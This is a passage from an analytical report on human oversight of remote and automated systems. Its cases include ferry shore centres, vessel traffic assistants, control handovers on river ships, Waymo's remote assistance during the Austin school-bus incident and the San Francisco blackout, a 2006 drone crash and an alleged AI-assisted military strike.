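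The fear of confusing ships has some experimental support, since some pilots in Brandt's simulator study mixed up which aircraft had which problem. The worry about boredom is also plausible, because many crossings last only 10 to 30 minutes and follow the same route every time. A remote operator could have too little to do for most of a shift and then have two ships needing help at once, and an average workload rating would not reveal either problem.

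Klang and colleagues helped set up a ferry centre in Stockholm that provides evidence from live use, though only from early tests. They first interviewed four skippers by telephone about stressful situations. They developed seven scenarios from these interviews and project meetings, and crews and technical experts worked through four of them in a ship simulator in autumn 2023. In one scenario, unusual rudder movements alert the operator on shore that a skipper is having trouble steering in heavy rain. A colleague on the bridge could see that the skipper was struggling, but the shore operator would have to infer it from the rudder and might need to call to find out whether the cause was poor visibility, strong wind or a fault.

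Live tests followed in summer 2024, when the centre checked the ferries' equipment and contacted the crews every day. Klang and colleagues judged these checks useful, but they did not report how many faults the crews would have missed without them. The tests suggest that a shore team can take over some routine monitoring, but they provide little evidence about emergencies, which may take years to occur often enough to study.

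### What operators learn from a radio call

Vessel traffic services are a much older form of remote monitoring. Their operators follow ships by radar and transponder, a device that broadcasts a ship's identity and position, and pass on information by radio, but they do not steer the ships. *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty of the job with a 2009 accident near Gothenburg. An operator noticed a radar track moving strangely and assumed it was a fishing boat because there was no transponder signal. It was the chemical tanker *Maria M*, which ran aground outside the area the service covered.

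The operator had perceived the track but misunderstood what it meant. Investigators blamed several factors, including poor teamwork on the tanker and the crew's limited knowledge of their equipment, but also concluded that the operator should have reacted. Software could help in such a case by pointing out that a ship has no transponder signal and is moving unusually. It would do harm if it labelled the ship a fishing boat, because that would give a wrong guess more authority.

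Praetorius and colleagues tested a digital assistant with four experienced operators from two Swedish centres. The assistant, which builds on an earlier concept for air traffic control towers, displayed short messages about events such as a lost signal or a ship heading for shallow water. In some cases the operator could let it contact the ship. The test took place in a simulator in Linköping, where a researcher secretly triggered the messages, so the study evaluated the idea of an assistant rather than the abilities of any existing AI system. Each operator spent about 90 minutes in the simulator, followed by an interview of about 35 minutes.

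The operators delegated some tasks, though they differed in how many. They thought suggestions could be valuable under heavy stress, but did not always agree with the suggestions or understand what information they were based on. For urgent matters, they all preferred the radio. One explained that a person on the ship could press "acknowledge" without understanding the message. When the crew answers by voice, the operator can hear them hesitate or repeat an instruction wrongly, and so can tell that something is wrong.

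This is a problem of common ground. The operators asked for the assistant to show whether a ship had received and acknowledged each message. That would remove some uncertainty, but an acknowledgement would show only that somebody had pressed a button. Other ships on the same radio channel can also hear a spoken warning and adjust their plans, whereas a message to one ship informs only that ship. Replacing a call with a message could therefore save the operator time but leave other ships less informed.

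The timing and placement of the assistant's messages also mattered. While one operator was dealing with a ship dragging its anchor, the assistant displayed a reminder that nobody had looked at another area for 20 minutes. The reminder was accurate, but the operator did not care about it at that moment. The messages also appeared away from the ships they concerned, so operators had to look away from the traffic to read them. They wanted each message next to the relevant ship, and a list of past messages to consult later.

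Another participant said that "it delegated tasks to me". The assistant started every exchange, and operators could not ask it questions or give it tasks. Although it was meant to reduce their work, in this respect it gave them more requests to handle. A language model that answers questions could make this easier to fix, but it would still need to detect when operators were too busy for a message.

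Four people are enough to uncover problems like these but not to estimate how common they are. Three of the four had taken part in earlier workshops for the project, and two were supervising waters they did not normally cover, which made unusual movements harder to recognise. The researchers also recorded where the operators looked but left those data out of this analysis, so the results do not show whether the assistant helped the operators notice events sooner.

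Man and Persson heard similar accounts from the ferries. People in the same workplace convey a lot through gestures and brief remarks, but a remote centre and a crew have to put all of it into words, often under time pressure. Engineers at one shore centre said they spent a lot of time working out with crews what was happening on board. On hybrid ferries, changing between battery modes already takes a lot of talk between the bridge and engine room, and participants expected this coordination to become harder with some of the people on shore. Some of the time an aid saves on monitoring may therefore go into communication.

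### Transferring control of a river ship

In November 2025, the Dutch research institute MARIN concluded that remote navigation of inland ships was promising but not yet feasible without significant safeguards. Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency responsible for Dutch waterways, had commissioned the assessment, *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing* (Schipper and Hijdra, 2025). Researchers observed remote navigation in the port of Rotterdam twice, once from a ship and once from the remote centre. They analysed the tasks involved, met with experts and examined data from a 96-metre cargo ship on the Rhine.

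They worried most about losing the data link completely. Without a reliable fallback, such as software that can keep the ship safe by itself, they wanted a competent person to remain in the wheelhouse. They did not consider a track pilot, which keeps a ship on a set line, to be enough because it cannot detect and avoid other ships or bridges. They assumed that somebody elsewhere on board would need at least three minutes to reach the wheelhouse, understand the situation and gain control. A ship moving at 15 kilometres an hour travels 750 metres in that time.

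Under this arrangement, the person in the wheelhouse stands by instead of steering. This can lead to the out-of-the-loop problem, because someone already in the wheelhouse does not have to walk there but may still lack an up-to-date understanding of the traffic.

Planned transfers of control are easier because both operators can prepare. Schipper and Hijdra recommend making them on a straight stretch of water without traffic, with the engines at zero and the rudder nearly centred. The two operators should compare their instrument readings and check the controls. Because this distracts both of them from navigation, a third person should keep a lookout. Schipper and Hijdra also recommend safeguards against an operator on shore accidentally leaving the ship without anyone in control. Unless the ship can stay safe without an operator, the operator on shore should not be able to end remote control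 alone, and should keep steering until somebody on board takes over.

Control of the ship on the Rhine was transferred 14 times during about seven hours of remote operation spread over five months. Six of the transfers appeared to be short tests, so the researchers examined the other eight. They checked the three minutes before and after each transfer for sudden corrections that might indicate that the new operator had misjudged the situation, and found no sign of an emergency. This is encouraging, but even if three in ten transfers caused trouble, eight in a row would be trouble-free about once in 17 times. The data also cannot show whether an operator misunderstood the traffic but did not need to act on it.

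A planned transfer would be a good time to measure awareness in real operations. Just before it begins, a researcher could ask both operators where the nearest ships are, what they will do next and whether any equipment has a fault. Their answers would show which information fails to reach the person taking over. If the ship is on a quiet stretch of water and a lookout is on duty, asking a few questions would be much less dangerous than interrupting someone in the middle of a manoeuvre.

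When work moves ashore, people also have to write down things they used to do from memory. Boatmasters on inland ships often plan a voyage almost intuitively, from their knowledge of the route. If the shore operator makes the plan, Schipper and Hijdra want a procedure that specifies what information the boatmaster must provide, and they want the boatmaster to review and correct the plan before departure. They also recommend choosing shore operators who have worked on the same ship. That is sensible now, but future operators will find it harder to gain experience on board if crews shrink.

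Man and Persson found no agreement about who should be in charge. Some navigators wanted people on board to keep control of manoeuvres for now, while an engineer from a remote centre thought the centre should have control from the start and hand it to the crew only when necessary. One company planned to expand the centre's responsibilities in phases but had largely not defined how control would pass between the centre and the crew. Participants worried that in an emergency both sides might hesitate or give conflicting orders.

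Financial incentives make the disagreement harder to settle. One operator of a remote centre estimated that crews account for 50% to 60% of operating costs on short ferry routes, and its business model relied largely on cutting crew costs. Rules that require crews to stay on board remove much of that saving. In the near term, remote centres may therefore be easier to justify as extra support for a full crew, as Klang and colleagues presented theirs, than as a replacement for part of it.

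## Incident records from robotaxis, drones and military targeting

Investigators work backwards from emergencies, which researchers rarely see when they visit a control centre. Robotaxi records have been unusually detailed since late 2025 because federal investigators, California regulators and a US senator all pressed the companies for information.

### How a robotaxi asks for help

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance. His office published the replies together, including those from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo described its procedure in some detail.

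When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, it sends a specific question, and software assigns the question to an available agent who is certified to answer that type. The agent answers and goes back to a general pool to wait for a question from another car. Waymo's letter gives the average time from question to answer as "a matter of seconds". The car keeps control throughout and can reject the answer. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a path that an agent had suggested because a cyclist was about to cross it.

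This reverses the arrangement in most of the experiments, where software gave advice and a person decided. Here the car detects the problem, selects the relevant details and generates the question, and the person makes a single judgement. Agents do not watch the cars between questions, so they start each one with no knowledge of the street.

The companies give their remote staff different powers:

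| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve one the vehicle proposes | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from overseas (medians) |
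| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo also has a tool that can move a stopped car at 2 mph off a fast road, but the company says it has never used the tool outside training.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats the delays as a serious risk, especially for the half of Waymo's agents who work in the Philippines. The research it cites found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but the report acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second from overseas probably matters little when the agent needs several seconds to look and answer. Agents' knowledge of local traffic rules seems a more important concern. The report raises this too, because the overseas agents need a Philippine driving licence but not a US one.

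None of the seven companies would say how often its agents intervene. Waymo reasonably argued that the raw number of requests would mean little, since its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. But Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret.

Staffing figures give only a rough upper limit on how often remote agents answer cars' requests for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. This ratio is not a fan-out in the usual sense, because no agent is responsible for a particular set of 43 cars. If an answer takes 20 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could give about 2.1 million answers a week. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so agents could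 give at most about one answer every two miles, and the true rate could be a tiny fraction of that.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

The clearest public example of a wrong answer comes from Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

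At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms. The street has two lanes each way, a turning lane and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

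The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle went by on the car's side of the road, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not published what the agent saw. It is tempting to say that the agent lost situation awareness, but the known facts fit several explanations:

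- The agent may not have seen the signals. The lights were strobing, so a still picture could have caught them dark, and the vehicles passing between the car and the bus could have hidden the stop arms for a moment.
- The agent may have seen the bus but misjudged it, perhaps because so many other drivers were going past.
- The agent may have understood the scene perfectly well and pressed the wrong button.

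Only the first two would be failures of awareness. The question's wording may also have contributed, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have made the answer clearer. Waymo assesses its agents partly on handling time, which might encourage quick answers, though nothing published so far connects that to this event.

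Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US licence or had received outdated pictures. A missing licence seems unlikely, since the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's exception for foreign licences covers its staff in the Philippines. A normal delay of 150 milliseconds could hardly have mattered, because the stop arms stayed out until after the car had passed, but a picture that had frozen for several seconds might have.

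Investigators could narrow down the cause by showing the same pictures and question to other trained agents. If many also answered "No", the display or the wording would be the likely cause, whereas if almost none did, the cause would more probably be something about this agent on this occasion. This test should be practical because Waymo logs every interaction and already trains agents on recordings of real events.

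The car's part in the event deserves as much attention as the agent's. It had stopped on its own, then moved because of a single answer from a remote agent, which is roughly the reverse of automation bias. A mistaken "yes" would have delayed an empty car by a minute or so, while a mistaken "no" could have killed a child. A "no" should therefore require more evidence. Waymo could keep the car stopped until a second agent agreed. If each agent were wrong once in 200 answers and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 40,000. But two agents looking at the same poor picture would often make the same mistake, so a better picture might help more than a second opinion.

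### The same violation with a different cause

Most public information about Waymo cars and school buses does not involve agents. In December 2025, the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which mentions no agent, explains that a release deployed that September had changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and finished installing a correction on 17 November.

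The January event happened after the correction, and in that case the car moved off after an agent's answer. To the bus driver, this failure would look the same as a software error, so using the number of school-bus violations to judge remote assistance would also count many software errors.

Waymo's school-bus violations continued. Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported that the NTSB had added an incident on 25 March to its investigation. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review came after Waymo had declared the correction complete. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA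 ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

Neither agency appears to have published a finding on what the agent knew. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving vehicle safety, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. As of early December 2026, the board had apparently not determined a probable cause.

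### The San Francisco blackout

The Austin incident involved one wrong answer from one agent. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of the agents' answers came too late, though all the answers may have been right.

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, and the city, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), supply most of this timeline:

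| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings are losing power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed their usual number, and answers slow down |
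| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 | City dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about self-driving cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, but some accounts, including the hearing summary from SFCTA, the county transportation authority, count the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to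 retrieve the car in the other 63 or so.

Cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so the software could evidently handle a dark traffic light. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems largely right, though the policy of waiting for confirmation was part of the cars' design.

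### Why the queue grew

A surge of requests can quickly overwhelm a pool of agents. If 70 agents, the number Waymo gave two months later, faced 1,500 requests at once, each would have about 21 to answer. Clearing the backlog would take about 7 minutes at 20 seconds per request, or about 21 minutes at 60 seconds. Waymo has not published the real handling times, and some of the 70 would have been busy with cars in other cities.

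In practice, questions arrive over time, and a car waiting for an answer cannot send another. Suppose instead that 600 cars are driving in the blackout and each drives for four minutes between questions. If an answer takes 20 seconds, the cars send about 138 questions a minute. The agents can answer 210 a minute, so cars rarely wait for a free agent.

If an answer takes 60 seconds, the agents can give only 70 a minute, so each car gets one every 600/70 = 8.6 minutes. In that time it drives for four minutes, waits 3.6 minutes for an agent and takes one minute to get its answer. At any moment about 320 cars are stopped in the street, 250 waiting for an agent and 70 getting an answer. Each stop lasts about 4.6 minutes, so it counts as one of the state's two-minute stops. Tripling the handling time has turned a negligible queue into a traffic jam. A jammed, unlit junction also plausibly takes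 longer to judge than an ordinary one.

Averages also don't show which car is waiting. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, a car blocking an ambulance waits as long as one in an empty side street. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written within days of the blackout, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested poor sorting of requests as one possible cause of the jams. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents freed them would have mattered, but that order is hard to see when each car is treated as a separate case.

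Smith also considered that wireless links might have failed or that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. Waymo later described a backlog, which fits the third explanation better, but did not disclose the order in which it handled requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since created a kind of triage for operational problems.

### Who knew what during the blackout

The city's dispatchers knew which car was blocking an ambulance, and Waymo could move it or send someone who could, but the dispatchers had to tell Waymo through a telephone hotline. They called it 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, an average of five minutes a call. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

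This was a failure of team situation awareness even if every agent understood every junction perfectly. An agent confirming that one car could cross didn't need to know that hundreds of others were sending the same request, but somebody responsible for the whole fleet did. According to Waymo's filing, the company has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic lights, which suggests that the pattern was not obvious soon enough in December.

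The same kind of link can work well for a single car. During a shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car sat unresponsive in the road. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer scanned a code on its side, reached Waymo's specialists and drove the car into a garage. This took less than three minutes, which was fast compared with the blackout but still a long time for an officer to spend on a car at the scene of a shooting.

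Waymo can now also tell its fleet about a regional outage, so that cars no longer need to request human checks at dark traffic lights, according to a company manager quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This should shorten the queue when agents are busiest and free them for harder cases. It also replaces hundreds of human checks with one decision about the region. If someone marks the wrong area, or leaves the mark in place after the power returns, the mistake affects every car there, and each car has to detect for itself that a particular light is working again.

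The city's dispatchers had similar trouble with the hotline before the blackout. In June 2025, they called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to step in then too.

### A drone crash without AI advice

Operators were losing track of remote machines long before AI advised them. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The NTSB published its findings in 2007.

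The ground station had two similar consoles, and the pilot flew the aircraft from one while a second person operated the camera from the other. When the pilot's console froze, he switched control to the camera console. Each console had a lever that controlled the engine's fuel when the console was used for flying and adjusted the lens opening when it was used for the camera. The lever's middle position held the lens setting steady during camera use but cut off the fuel during flying.

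The checklist required pilots to match the levers on the two consoles before switching control. The pilot did not follow it, so the engine stopped as soon as the second console took over. He noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. He then shut down the link to trigger the drone's lost-link program, which would make it climb and fly by itself until someone regained control. Without an engine it could not climb, and it sank out of the antenna's reach.

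The evidence for lost awareness is strong in this crash. The pilot noticed the descent but misunderstood its cause, and his remedy made sense only if the engine was running. The NTSB attributed the crash to the missed checklist and to the absence of a flight instructor who should have been in the station. It also criticised the unresolved console failures and weak oversight of the programme.

A console that could not take control until its lever matched the other one would probably have prevented the crash, and a plain warning that the fuel was off might have too. Neither safeguard requires AI. Almost two decades later, the Dutch researchers who studied remote river ships similarly recommended that both operators compare instrument readings before a transfer. The crash is a useful baseline for newer incidents because it shows how much can go wrong in an ordinary change of console. If a ship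 is lost while its shore operator is using an AI adviser, investigators should check for mismatched levers before they blame the adviser.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In military targeting, software can help people decide what to attack, but outsiders have far less information about how it does so. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Palantir's targeting system, Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

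Press reports citing US officials list outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as causes. All three could have been present, but they concern different parts of the work. If a database still listed a building under a former use, a careful reviewer who consulted only that database would have approved the target. Ignored warnings would mean that someone had the right information but the person deciding did not receive it or did not act on it. Over-reliance would mean that the reviewer could have checked the recommendation but didn't. More time for each review might reduce over-reliance, but it would not help the reviewer detect an outdated record without another source to compare it with.

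The pace of the strikes is suggestive but weak evidence. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people presumably worked in parallel, and they may have prepared some targets long before the war. The average therefore does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and even software that works as designed can mislead its user by displaying an old record. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026).

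Human approval is a legal and moral safeguard, but it does not establish that the person understood what they approved. To judge that, investigators would need to know the date of the images on the reviewer's screen, who had received the warnings, how long the reviewer looked, and how often that reviewer rejected a target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Until they are released, the claim that AI reduced anyone's awareness in this case remains an allegation from unpublished sources.

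### Failures without a count of successes

Markey's office argues that the Austin event casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It does so for Waymo, whose car followed a wrong answer and drove past a stopped bus. But Waymo's letter said only that its car *can* reject advice, which one incident does not disprove, and the event is not direct evidence about the other six companies' software.

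One incident is not enough to calculate an error rate without knowing how many questions Waymo's agents answered. If they answered 50 questions about school buses that winter and got one wrong, their error rate was 2%. If they answered 50,000, it was 0.002%. The public record is consistent with both rates, but they would justify very different decisions about whether the cars should keep asking people. Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, so a fair comparison would also need an error rate for human drivers.

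The failures that become public are also an uneven sample. The Austin bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and a district without them would probably have fewer violations on record. During the blackout, the city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but its transport agency says its staff prioritized running the service over writing reports. Records are therefore likely to be least complete in the worst conditions. Companies can also withhold information. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how Waymo at first refused to tell California regulators how many stops its cars had made. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later.

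Public records leave out most of the useful help that remote agents give, because when an agent stops a car from entering a flooded street, for example, there is no accident to investigate. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) mentions that a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The public knows about this assistance only because there was a crash.

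Waymo reports 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers had in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. If that is accurate, wrong answers from agents cannot be causing many serious crashes. The figure does not show how much agents contribute to safety, because it covers the whole service and the cars might have done as well, or worse, without them.

The missing counts probably exist, because Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Aurora all record remote assistance sessions and several already audit a sample. A regulator could require each company to draw answered requests at random, have a second person judge them without seeing the original answer, and publish the share of wrong answers for each type of question. If reviewers found no errors in 300 random answers about school buses, they could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. A similar review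 of the first day of the Iran war would have to include the targets that people rejected, because human judgement might have prevented a mistake in those cases.
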